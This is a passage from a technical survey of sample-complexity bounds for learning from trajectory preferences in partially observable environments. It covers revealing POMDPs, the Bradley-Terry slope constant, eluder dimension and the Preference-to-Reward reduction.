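| One-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing | $S^4A^2O^2(S^2A+SO)/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | Liu and colleagues, converted from regret |
| $m$-step $\alpha$-weakly revealing | $S^4A^{6m-4}(S^2A+SO)/(\alpha^4\varepsilon^2)$ | Liu and colleagues, converted from total shortfall |
| $m$-step $\alpha$-revealing | $S^2OA^m(1+SA/O)/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | Chen, Bai and Mei |
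| $\gamma$-well-conditioned PSR of rank $r$ | $\mathrm{poly}(r,1/\gamma,n,A)\cdot\beta/\varepsilon^2$ | *Optimistic MLE* |
| $m$-step decodable | $\mathrm{poly}(r,A^m)\cdot\beta/\varepsilon^2$ | *Optimistic MLE* |
| Regular PSR of rank $r$ | polynomial in $r$, $1/\rho$, $n$, $A$, $\log O$ and the log-size of the model class, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Zhan and colleagues |

Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the first two bounds by 16 and that of Chen, Bai and Mei by 4. The papers define $\alpha$ through slightly different norms, so comparisons between rows are only rough. The bounds also far exceed what easy problems require. For the two-room robot with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula of Chen, Bai and Mei gives about 850,000 episodes before constants and logarithms, although the robot has only 256 possible trajectories. The bounds are useful for showing how the required number of episodes scales,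 but they don't include the considerable computation that OMLE needs.

### How many episodes are necessary

Before 2023, the known lower bounds for revealing POMDPs were much weaker than the upper bounds. For example, the modified lock gives a lower bound on the number of episodes that grows as $1/\alpha$, while the best algorithm needs a number that grows as $1/\alpha^2$. Chen and colleagues closed this gap and narrowed several others. The table gives their comparison, which omits logarithms and powers of $H$ and, for the upper bounds, assumes that $O$ is at least of order $SA$.

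| | One-step revealing | $m$-step revealing, $m\ge2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, upper bound | $S^2OA/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $S^2OA^m/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Episodes, lower bound | $SO^{1/2}A/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(S^{3/2}+SA)\,O^{1/2}A^{m-1}/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Regret, upper bound | $(S^2O^2A/\alpha^2)^{1/2}\,T^{1/2}$ | $(S^2OA^m/\alpha^2)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ |
| Regret, lower bound | $(SO^{1/2}A/\alpha^2)^{1/2}\,T^{1/2}$ | $(SO^{1/2}A^m/\alpha^2)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ |

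The dependence on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ now matches in every row pair, but the dependence on the number of states $S$ does not. With visible states, the best possible algorithms need a number of episodes proportional to $S$. The lower bound for one-step revealing POMDPs is also proportional to $S$, but in the multi-step case it grows as $S^{3/2}$ once $S$ exceeds $A^2$. Hidden states therefore require more episodes in the multi-step case, even with the best possible algorithm. The upper bounds grow as $S^2$ in both cases, and these papers don't establish which exponent is right. The one-step lower bound holds for $\alpha\le1/(5H)$ and $\varepsilon\le0.01$, among other conditions, so it applies to sensors that reveal little in any single step.

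The hard examples combine the lock with uniformity testing, the statistical problem of deciding whether samples come from a uniform distribution or from one that differs slightly from it. With $O$ possible outcomes, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{O}$ samples, which is why the lower bounds contain the factor $O^{1/2}$.

One-step revealing POMDPs allow regret of order $T^{1/2}$ over $T$ episodes. In the multi-step case, any algorithm whose regret bound is polynomial in the other quantities has regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$ on some problem. Over a million episodes, with all other factors equal, this is the difference between 1,000 and 10,000.

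The exponent 2/3 arises when information and reward require different actions. Suppose a robot's sensor works only after the robot switches on a lamp, and switching it on forfeits the reward for that episode. If the robot explores for $N$ episodes, it loses about $N$ in total during them, and its policy then falls short of the optimum by about $\sqrt{C/N}$ in each remaining episode, where $C$ stands for $S^2OA^m/\alpha^2$. The total loss, about $N+T\sqrt{C/N}$, is smallest when $N$ is of order $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which gives the same order as the upper bound in the table. In a one-step revealing POMDP, the learner gets informative observations whatever it does, so it can learn while following its best policy. By the simulation argument above, the same $T^{2/3}$ lower bound applies to a preference-based learner wherever the reward in the hard problem is a fixed function of the trajectory.

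### Known rewards

All of these results assume that the reward depends only on what the learner observes, so that it cannot give information about the hidden state that the observations do not contain. In both papers by Liu and co-authors, the reward for each observation lies between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the reward function from the start. Zhan and colleagues let the reward depend on the current observation and action. Chen and colleagues also allow random rewards and scale them so that an episode's total is at most 1.

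OMLE begins by ranking models and policies by their predicted value and uses this ranking to guide exploration, but a preference-based learner cannot compute the ranking because it does not know the utility. *Optimistic MLE* also presents reward-free OMLE, which avoids this problem by learning a model of the dynamics accurate enough to find near-optimal policies for every reward function. Its guarantee requires a somewhat stronger structural condition on the model class. With such a model, a learner could finish exploring before asking the evaluator any questions, whereas the preference-based version of OMLE learns the utility and the dynamics together.

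## What comparisons of whole trajectories reveal about a utility

How hard it is to infer a utility from comparisons depends on how noisy the evaluator's answers are and on which utilities the learner considers possible. Hidden states don't affect this inference as long as the utility depends only on observations and actions, so most of the relevant results come from work on environments with visible states.

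### From utility differences to answers

The evaluator prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability $\sigma(x)$, where $x = u(\tau) - u(\tau')$ is the utility difference and the link function $\sigma$ is increasing. The evaluator always prefers exactly one of the two trajectories, so $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, and two equally good trajectories are each preferred half the time. The most common choice of $\sigma$ is the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

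The learner can estimate a utility difference by repeating the same comparison many times and applying the inverse link to the observed frequency. Suppose the true difference between the robot's bright log and its dark log is 1, so the evaluator prefers the bright log with probability about 0.73. If the evaluator prefers it in 76 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is $\ln(0.76/0.24) \approx 1.15$. An error of 0.03 in the frequency thus produces an error of 0.15 in the estimated difference.

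In general, inverting the link multiplies a small error in the frequency by about $1/\sigma'(x)$, so flat parts of the link cause large errors. If utilities lie between 0 and $B$, the slope constant is

$$\kappa = \min_{|x|\le B} \sigma'(x), \qquad\text{and for the logistic link}\qquad \frac{1}{\kappa} = e^{B} + 2 + e^{-B}.$$

For the robot, $B = 1$ and $\kappa \approx 0.197$. Some papers use $\kappa$ for the inverse of this quantity, including *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) and *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025). Feng and Fu give the inverse as 2 for the logistic link, but it is at least 4 because the logistic slope never exceeds 1/4.

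### What no number of comparisons can settle

Comparisons can determine a utility only up to an additive constant, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's utility leaves all differences, and therefore all answers, unchanged. The constant does not affect the choice of policy, since it shifts the value of every policy equally. The learner can fix the constant by setting the utility of one stored trajectory to zero and measuring all the others against it. An optimistic learner must fix it in some such way, since it could otherwise raise a model's predicted value just by adding a constant.

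If the utility is a sum of scores for single steps, different sets of scores can give the same utility. For example, raising all scores at step 1 by three points and lowering all scores at step 2 by three points changes no trajectory's utility. Feedback on whole trajectories therefore cannot reveal such a shift, and the shift does not affect the choice of policy.

Other gaps in the learner's knowledge are more serious. Wang and colleagues assume that the learner knows the link function and that $\kappa$ is positive. For each assumption, they give an example in which the best policy is impossible to identify without it. In both examples, an episode starts in a state $s_0$ and ends in $s_1$, $s_2$ or $s_3$, and the utility depends only on the final state. Action $b$ always leads to $s_2$, while action $a$ is a gamble between $s_1$ and $s_3$.

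In the example with an unknown link, the evaluator prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ with probability 0.7, $s_2$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.8, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ with probability 0.903. The logistic link explains these numbers with utilities of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. They also fit a link made of straight lines, which has slope 1 for differences up to 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond that:

$$\sigma_2(x) = \tfrac12 + x \;\;(0\le x\le 0.3), \qquad \sigma_2(x) = 0.8 + 0.516\,(x-0.3)\;\;(x > 0.3).$$

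With this link, the utilities are 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The two explanations match on every comparison but differ in the relative sizes of the gaps. The gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ is 1.64 times the gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ under the logistic link, and 1.5 times under this link. If action $a$ leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39, the best action depends on which link is used.

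| Link | $u(s_1)$ | $u(s_2)$ | $u(s_3)$ | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | 0 | $b$ |
| Straight lines | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | 0 | $a$ |

The printed proof contains errors that do not affect the lemma itself. It gives $s_1$ the probability 0.39 and $s_3$ the probability 0.61, which makes $a$ worth −0.515 under the logistic link and −0.105 under the second link, so $b$ is best under both. Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped the two probabilities. Undoing the swap makes the example work, although the best actions are then the reverse of those the proof names. The example works for any probability of $s_1$ between about 0.600 and 0.621. The printed formula for the second link is also wrong for negative differences, where it should be $\sigma_2(x) = 1 - \sigma_2(-x)$.

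In the example without a slope bound, the evaluator never makes a mistake and always prefers $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these answers, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. If action $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability, its expected utility is −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second. An evaluator who never errs reveals only the order of the outcomes. To judge a gamble, the learner also needs to know how far apart their utilities are, which it can infer only from how often the evaluator errs.

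Both examples also apply to POMDPs, because an environment with visible states is a POMDP whose observation is the state. Its emission matrix is the identity, so it is one-step revealing with $\alpha = 1$. Even perfectly informative observations therefore can't make up for an unknown link or an evaluator who never errs.

### The price of nearly certain answers

The logistic evaluator rarely errs when the utility difference is large. After $m$ comparisons, the observed preference frequency has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt m)$, so the estimated utility difference has a standard error of at most about $1/(2\kappa\sqrt m)$. By this argument, about $1/(4\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons are enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of $\varepsilon$. The factor $1/\kappa^2$ appears in many of the published bounds and grows quickly as utility differences get larger.

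| Largest difference $B$ | Chance that the worse trajectory wins | $1/\kappa$ | $1/\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 | 485 million |

If each step can add up to 1 to the utility, the largest difference is $H$, and $1/\kappa$ grows exponentially with $H$. A bound that is polynomial in $H$ and $1/\kappa$ is then exponential in $H$. This growth comes from the logistic link, not from comparisons in general. A linear link that rises from 0 at $-B$ to 1 at $B$ has slope $1/(2B)$, so $1/\kappa^2$ is only 400 for $B = 10$. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, *Human-in-the-loop* avoids the factor by assuming a linear preference model.

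The $1/\kappa^2$ growth in the number of comparisons comes partly from a crude estimate of the noise. When one trajectory wins almost every time, its win frequency varies little from sample to sample. The standard error of that frequency over $m$ comparisons is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, where $p = \sigma(x)$, and for the logistic link $p(1-p)$ equals the slope $\sigma'(x)$. The number of comparisons needed is therefore about $1/(\sigma'(x)\,\varepsilon^2)$, which grows as $1/\kappa$ instead of $1/\kappa^2$. At a difference of 5, this is about $150/\varepsilon^2$.

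Schlaginhaufen and colleagues obtain the same improvement for a complete learning algorithm. They assume visible states, utilities linear in $d$ features, and access to a solver that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward. Their regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{d^3T/\kappa}$, up to logarithmic factors. This corresponds to $d^3/(\kappa\varepsilon^2)$ rounds for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. They report that the earlier regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues scales with $1/\kappa$, which becomes $1/\kappa^2$ when converted into rounds.

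The dependence on $B$ is still exponential. Wang and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a local measure of the slope could replace the global minimum. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the first algorithm that removes the exponential factor. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest utility difference, here $B$. They study a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, so there are no dynamics to learn.

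They argue that the difficulty lies in the choice of opponent. A good response and an excellent one both beat a poor response nearly every time, so these comparisons give little information about which of the two is better. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves the opponent as it learns. It runs for about $B$ intervals, and in each it learns to beat a fixed opponent policy almost as often as the best policy would. The resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next interval.

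While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, the best policy almost always beats it. The learned policy must then beat the opponent clearly more than half the time, which is possible only if its utility is higher by some constant. After about $B$ such increases, the opponent is good enough for the comparisons to be informative. If a response's utility is at most 1 higher than that of the opponent's response, its shortfall in utility is at most $20B$ times its shortfall in winning probability, with no exponential factor.

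SE-POPO needs on the order of $dB^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the utility class. For $B = 10$, $B^7$ is ten million, compared with 485 million for $1/\kappa^2$ and 22,000 for $1/\kappa$. Ignoring constants, $B^7$ drops below $e^B$ only when $B$ exceeds about 21. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO's responses won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, a small gain over the 73.0% and 72.4% for two competing methods.

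The theorem also assumes that the preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses, although an appendix extends it to a more general complexity measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues leave multi-step episodes to future work. Random dynamics would be an obstacle in such episodes, because two equally good policies can produce trajectories of very different utility. For example, the robot ends in the dark about 26% of the time even under its best policy. A better opponent policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the evaluator sees two trajectories of similar utility.

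With a fixed reference, an exponential factor can be unavoidable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, divide each episode into $m$ segments of equal length. An evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up with probability $\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $x$ is the segment's total reward. This is like comparing the segment with an imaginary one of utility zero. They study linear MDPs, environments with visible states whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. With known transitions, both their upper and their lower bound on regret over $T$ episodes contain the factor

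$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)d\sqrt{Tm},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. For $H = 10$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the exponential is 148 with one segment, 12 with two and 1.6 with ten. Squaring it to convert regret into episodes gives $e^{Hr_{\max}/m}$, the same order as $1/\kappa$ for a segment. The lower bound concerns ratings, so it doesn't rule out better results for learners who can choose both trajectories in a comparison. It does show how much shorter clips can help when the utility is a sum over them.

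### How many utilities the learner must tell apart

The slope constant determines how many comparisons a single utility difference takes. How many differences the learner has to estimate depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$ of utilities it considers possible. The usual measure is the eluder dimension. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, a trajectory $\tau_i$ is $\varepsilon'$-independent of earlier trajectories $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{i-1}$ if two utilities $f, g \in \mathcal{F}$ satisfy

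$$\sqrt{\sum_{j<i}\big(f(\tau_j)-g(\tau_j)\big)^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon' \qquad\text{and}\qquad |f(\tau_i)-g(\tau_i)|\;\ge\;\varepsilon'.$$

A new trajectory is $\varepsilon'$-independent of earlier ones if some $f$ and $g$ in $\mathcal{F}$ nearly agree on all the earlier ones but disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every trajectory is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it.

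If the utility can be any function of the trajectory, knowing the utility of one trajectory gives no information about the utility of another. Two utilities can agree on the first 255 of the robot's 256 trajectories and differ on the last, so the eluder dimension is at least 256. In general, this dimension is of order $(OA)^H$.

A utility linear in $d$ known features has an eluder dimension of order $d$, up to a logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Utilities that add up a score for each observation-action pair at each step are a special case. They have $HOA$ features, or 16 for the robot, which record which pair occurred at which step. Because exactly one pair occurs at each step, only $H(OA-1)+1 = 13$ of these features are linearly independent. From the utilities of 13 suitably chosen trajectories, the learner can calculate the other 243. With comparisons, it can set one of the 13 utilities to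 zero and estimate the other 12 relative to it.

Additive utilities can't express a preference about how events at different steps relate, such as wanting the robot to end in the room where it started. An intermediate option is to score each window of $k$ consecutive observation-action pairs. The following table lists the number of features for the robot and for a larger problem with ten observations, ten actions and ten steps. The rows for additive and window utilities show the linear bound evaluated at these counts.

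| Utility class | Eluder dimension, up to constants and logarithms | Robot | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in $d$ features | $d$ | $d$ | $d$ |
| Additive over observation-action pairs | $HOA$ | 16 | 1,000 |
| Additive over windows of two pairs | $(H-1)(OA)^2$ | 48 | 90,000 |
| Arbitrary function of the trajectory | $(OA)^H$ | 256 | $10^{20}$ |

None of these numbers depends on how many hidden states there are or how well the observations reveal them. A POMDP can therefore have dynamics that are easy to learn and a utility class that is infeasible to learn, or the reverse.

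The unknown constant in the utility can also enlarge the class. For linear utilities, it adds only one feature. For a general class $\mathcal{F}$ with values between 0 and $H$, Wang and colleagues prove that the class with constants added has eluder dimension at most of order $H\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\varepsilon/2)^{1.5}/\varepsilon$. They don't show that this increase is unavoidable, but any guarantee that relies on the bound includes the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

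### One score per episode or one per step

Comparisons give less information than per-step rewards, partly because each comparison covers whole episodes. Several recent papers isolate this effect by studying learners that receive a numerical total at the end of each episode.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* proves that learning from only a trajectory's total reward can take exponentially more episodes than learning from the reward at each step. It constructs two-step environments with known transitions and rewards that depend on an unknown direction in $d$ dimensions. A learner that observes the reward after each step can find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Any learner that observes only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$ to come within 0.1 of the optimum with probability at least 3/4.

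A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner chooses a unit vector $a$ at the first step, and the rewards depend on its inner product $x = \langle\theta, a\rangle$ with an unknown unit vector $\theta$. Let the two rewards be

$$r_1 = \frac{1+x}{4}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1-x}{4} + \max\!\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big), \qquad r_1+r_2 = \tfrac12 + \max\!\big(0,\,x-\tfrac12\big).$$

A learner who sees $r_1$ can find $\theta$ by trying $d$ linearly independent vectors. If the learner sees only the total, however, the informative parts of the two rewards cancel, and every vector scores exactly 1/2 unless $x$ exceeds 1/2. For $d = 100$, a random vector has less than a one in ten million chance of exceeding that threshold. Comparisons don't help, because two trajectories with equal utility each win half the time. The eluder dimension is of order $d$ for the first-step rewards but exponential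 in $d$ for the totals. Learning from trajectory feedback therefore requires the class of totals to be small.

The same paper shows that one score per episode can suffice without any assumption on the eluder dimension of the rewards, if the environment has a small coverability coefficient $C$. A coefficient of $C$ means that, at each step, a single distribution over state-action pairs gives every pair at least $1/C$ of the probability with which any policy reaches it. The learner also needs function classes that contain the true rewards and the optimal value function and are closed under the Bellman update, which computes the value at one step from the value at the next. If $d$ measures the size of these classes, about $CdH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, roughly $H$ times as many as a standard method needs with a reward at each step. For logistic comparisons, the paper proves the same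 kind of bound but omits a constant that depends on the steepness of the link function.

These guarantees assume visible states, and treating the whole history as the state doesn't extend them usefully to POMDPs. A given history is most likely under a policy that takes exactly the actions in it. Over all histories and actions up to the last step, these maximum probabilities sum to $A^H$. A single distribution with total probability 1 has to cover them all, so $C$ is $A^H$ if the learner considers all history-dependent policies. This calculation follows from the definition of coverability and is not a theorem in the paper.

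When rewards are linear, an exploring learner loses little by seeing only a single total for each trajectory. For linear MDPs with known transitions, Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ episodes is of order $d\sqrt{HT}$, up to logarithmic factors, however many equal segments the evaluator scores, and they give a lower bound of the same order. The number of segments therefore hardly matters when the scores are noisy totals, although it mattered greatly for the thumbs-up ratings.

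*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a guarantee for fixed datasets that requires more samples. Each trajectory comes with a number between 0 and $H$ whose mean is the trajectory's total reward. The learner sees the states, and the function classes satisfy conditions similar to those above. The data must also cover the best policy, meaning that this policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the policy that collected the data. Under these assumptions, about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough.

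Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ and conclude that having only total rewards adds one factor of $H$ to the sample complexity. Their hard example has deterministic transitions, two actions and $C \le 2$, so the extra factor comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number rather than from learning the dynamics. If the dataset contains logistic comparisons instead of totals, their bound depends on $H$ and $C$ in the same way, apart from constants of the preference model.

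These results assume the utility is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the utility is the product of $H$ rewards, each 0 or 1. Any learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even if transitions are deterministic and the data cover each step well. For instance, suppose the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each step, only one of which is right. Half the data at each step show the right action, but only one trajectory in $2^H$ gets every step right, which is about one in a million for $H = 20$. All the others have utility 0.

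When rewards are multiplied together, a single failed step hides the rewards of all the others. Other ways of combining rewards are less harmful. Ren and Xie prove polynomial bounds when differences between single-step rewards remain visible both in the final outcome and in the targets the learner uses to calculate values step by step.

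## Converting comparisons into reward labels

Several reward-based algorithms for POMDPs already have guarantees, so one way to learn from comparisons is to give such an algorithm estimated rewards. Wang and colleagues designed the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) to do this. It connects a base algorithm, which chooses policies and needs a reward for each trajectory it collects, to an evaluator, who only compares trajectories. After each episode, P2R returns a label, an estimate of the trajectory's utility. It requests new comparisons only when earlier ones don't determine the label accurately enough.

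### How P2R computes a label

Before learning starts, a random policy runs for one episode and produces a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. Every later comparison is against $\tau_0$, and every label estimates $u(\tau)-u(\tau_0)$. Using the same reference throughout fixes the additive constant that comparisons cannot determine. P2R also keeps a set of plausible utilities, initially the whole class $\mathcal{F}$. When the base algorithm submits a trajectory $\tau$, P2R proceeds as follows.

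1. If $\tau$ has occurred before, P2R returns the stored label.
2. Otherwise, it computes how much the plausible utilities disagree about $\tau$, which is the maximum of $\big[f(\tau)-f(\tau_0)\big]-\big[f'(\tau)-f'(\tau_0)\big]$ over all plausible $f$ and $f'$. If this is below a threshold $2\varepsilon_0$, P2R returns $f(\tau)-f(\tau_0)$ for any plausible $f$, without a comparison.
3. If the disagreement is larger, the evaluator compares $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ $m$ times. P2R inverts the link function by returning the number $\hat r$ in $[-H,H]$ for which $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to the share of comparisons that $\tau$ won.
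4. After such a measurement, it discards every utility whose squared deviations from the measured labels add up to more than a margin $\beta$.

Suppose the learner in the two-room robot problem knows that the utility depends only on the last reading and equals $a$ for bright and $b$ for dark, both unknown values between 0 and 1. The reference trajectory ends dark, and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$. Any other trajectory that ends dark has label 0 under every plausible utility, so it needs no comparison. For the first trajectory that ends bright, the plausible values of $a-b$ range from $-1$ to 1, so P2R has the evaluator compare it with the reference. If it wins 73% of the comparisons, its label is $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx0.99$. With $\beta=\varepsilon_0^2/4$, only utilities with $a-b$ within 0.025 of this label remain plausible. Their values of $a-b$ differ by at most 0.05, below the threshold of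 0.1, so P2R can label all remaining trajectories without further comparisons.

P2R uses the same reference trajectory throughout. A random policy usually produces a poor reference, so as the learner improves, more of its comparisons fall on the flat part of a logistic link, and P2R is subject to the full effect of the slope constant $\kappa$.

### Base algorithms that tolerate wrong labels

Labels from P2R are slightly wrong, so the base algorithm must tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm $g(\varepsilon)$-robust with sample complexity $C(\varepsilon,\delta)$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within $C(\varepsilon,\delta)$ episodes even when the reward of every trajectory is off by up to $g(\varepsilon)$.

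For finite environments with visible states, they show that any algorithm tolerates errors of up to $\varepsilon/(4H)$ in each single-step reward. Such errors change the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/4$, so a policy that is $\varepsilon/2$-optimal for the wrong rewards is $\varepsilon$-optimal for the true ones. The algorithm must therefore aim for $\varepsilon/2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, which increases the sample complexity by only a constant factor when it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

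A second result applies to any algorithm but gives a much smaller tolerance. It replaces each label $r$ with a biased coin flip that returns $2H$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{r}{4H}$ and $-2H$ otherwise, so the expected value is still $r$. If every label is off by at most the tolerance $g=1/C$, the probability of any sequence of $C$ coin flips changes by at most a factor of $e$, so the algorithm's failure probability at most triples. An algorithm that needs a million episodes would need labels accurate to one millionth.

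The definition of robustness treats the error as a fixed function of the trajectory, but in P2R the error can also depend on earlier trajectories, because the set of plausible utilities shrinks. The proof of the $\varepsilon/(4H)$ tolerance assumes a single fixed reward function, so it doesn't strictly cover labels whose errors depend on the past. The coin-flip argument does cover them, because it bounds the change in probability at each episode regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

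### No extra episodes, and about $d^2$ comparisons

Let $d$ be the eluder dimension of the utility class with constants added, at scale $\varepsilon_0$. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues assumes that the class contains the true utility, that the learner knows the link function, and that $\kappa$ is positive. If the base algorithm is $g(\varepsilon)$-robust, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the combination finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy using

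$$C(\varepsilon,\delta)\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\kappa^2 g(\varepsilon)^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons.}$$

Learning from comparisons takes one more episode than learning from rewards, and that episode supplies $\tau_0$. The proof sets $\varepsilon_0=g(\varepsilon)/2$ and $\beta=\varepsilon_0^2/4$, and has four steps.

The first step shows that measured labels are accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the win frequency after $m$ independent comparisons is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/m}$ of its expected value with probability at least $1-\delta'$. Inverting the link turns this into a label error of at most

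$$\frac{2}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}}.$$

Choosing $m$ of order $d\ln(d/\delta)/(\kappa^2\varepsilon_0^2)$ makes the error at most $\varepsilon_0/(4\sqrt d)$.

The second step shows that P2R measures at most $d$ labels. When it consults the evaluator about $\tau$, two plausible utilities disagree by at least $2\varepsilon_0$, so one of them is wrong about $\tau$ by at least $\varepsilon_0$. That utility nevertheless fits the earlier measurements. If there are at most $d$ of them, the square root of its summed squared errors on those trajectories is at most

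$$\sqrt\beta+\sqrt d\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_0}{4\sqrt d}=\frac{3}{4}\varepsilon_0 .$$

The new trajectory is therefore $\varepsilon_0$-independent of the earlier ones, and by definition no sequence of such trajectories is longer than $d$.

Third, the true utility always stays in the plausible set, because its squared deviations from the measured labels sum to at most $d\cdot\varepsilon_0^2/(16d)=\varepsilon_0^2/16$, which is less than $\beta$.

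Fourth, every label is within $2\varepsilon_0=g(\varepsilon)$ of its true value. Measured labels are more accurate than this, and an unmeasured label comes from a plausible utility that differs from the true one by less than $2\varepsilon_0$. Because the base algorithm is robust to errors of this size, it returns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. There are at most $d$ measurements, each using $m$ comparisons, so the total is at most $dm$, which is the stated bound.

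With $d=20$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $g=0.05$, the formula gives

$$\frac{20^2}{0.1^2\times0.05^2}=16{,}000{,}000$$

comparisons before constants and logarithms. The evaluator would judge only 20 pairs of trajectories, but each of them 800,000 times. The constants in the proof raise the total to about 30 billion for $\delta=0.05$. This is far too many for human evaluators. The result is more useful for showing what the number of comparisons depends on: it contains $d$, $\kappa$ and $g$, but not $C$.

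That independence from $C$ holds only if the tolerance doesn't depend on $C$. With the coin-flip conversion, $g=1/C$, and the bound becomes $d^2C^2/\kappa^2$. The same example would take $4\times10^{16}$ comparisons for a million episodes. P2R is therefore useful mainly with base algorithms whose own tolerance is better than $1/C$.

### Replacing states with observations

Wang and colleagues assume that states are visible, so they define a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, and the utility as a function of the trajectory. To apply P2R to a POMDP, one replaces each state $s_h$ with the observation $o_h$. Theorem 4 still holds after this substitution because P2R uses trajectories only as inputs to the candidate utilities, and the four proof steps involve only the link function, the utility class and its eluder dimension. No step requires the next observation to depend only on the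 current one.

The substitution assumes that the utility is a function of the observations and actions. If it also depended on the hidden rooms, two episodes with the same log could have different utilities, and the label stored for the first could be wrong for the second. A later section covers such utilities.

A base algorithm for POMDPs must also learn from a single reward at the end of each episode, because the evaluator compares whole trajectories. Many standard algorithms expect a reward at every step. Wang and colleagues let those algorithms use P2R by having the evaluator compare single state-action pairs instead. For the robot, the evaluator would judge a single light reading and command. This approach works only if the utility is a sum over steps and the evaluator can judge each step in isolation.

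OMLE can work with one reward per episode because it fits a model of the environment and computes the value of whole policies in it. The original version requires a known reward function, so Wang and colleagues add a second confidence set, which contains every utility that agrees with all labels so far to within a tolerance $\varepsilon'$. In each round, the adapted algorithm chooses the policy, dynamics and utility that together give the highest value. It then runs the chosen policy once to obtain a labelled trajectory, and runs the exploration policies to collect data on the dynamics, which needs no labels.

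The eluder dimension $d_{\mathcal F}$ of the utility class determines how much label error this algorithm tolerates, without added constants. If every label is accurate to $\varepsilon'$, each utility in the confidence set is within $2\varepsilon'$ of the truth on every labelled trajectory. Over $T$ rounds, its errors on new trajectories can add up to about $T\sqrt{d_{\mathcal F}}\,\varepsilon'$, or $\sqrt{d_{\mathcal F}}\,\varepsilon'$ per round. Keeping the per-round error below $\varepsilon$ therefore requires labels accurate to about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d_{\mathcal F}}$. The argument assumes only that each label is within this tolerance, so it also covers errors that depend on earlier episodes.

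Proposition 7 combines this algorithm with P2R. If the environment satisfies the generalized eluder-type condition with a $\xi$ of the usual square-root form, the learner finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy within

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2d_\Theta|\Pi_{\exp}|^2\ln|\Theta|}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{Hd_{\mathcal F}|\Pi_{\exp}|}{\varepsilon}\right)\ \text{episodes and}\quad \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_{\mathcal F}\,d^2}{\kappa^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons.}$$

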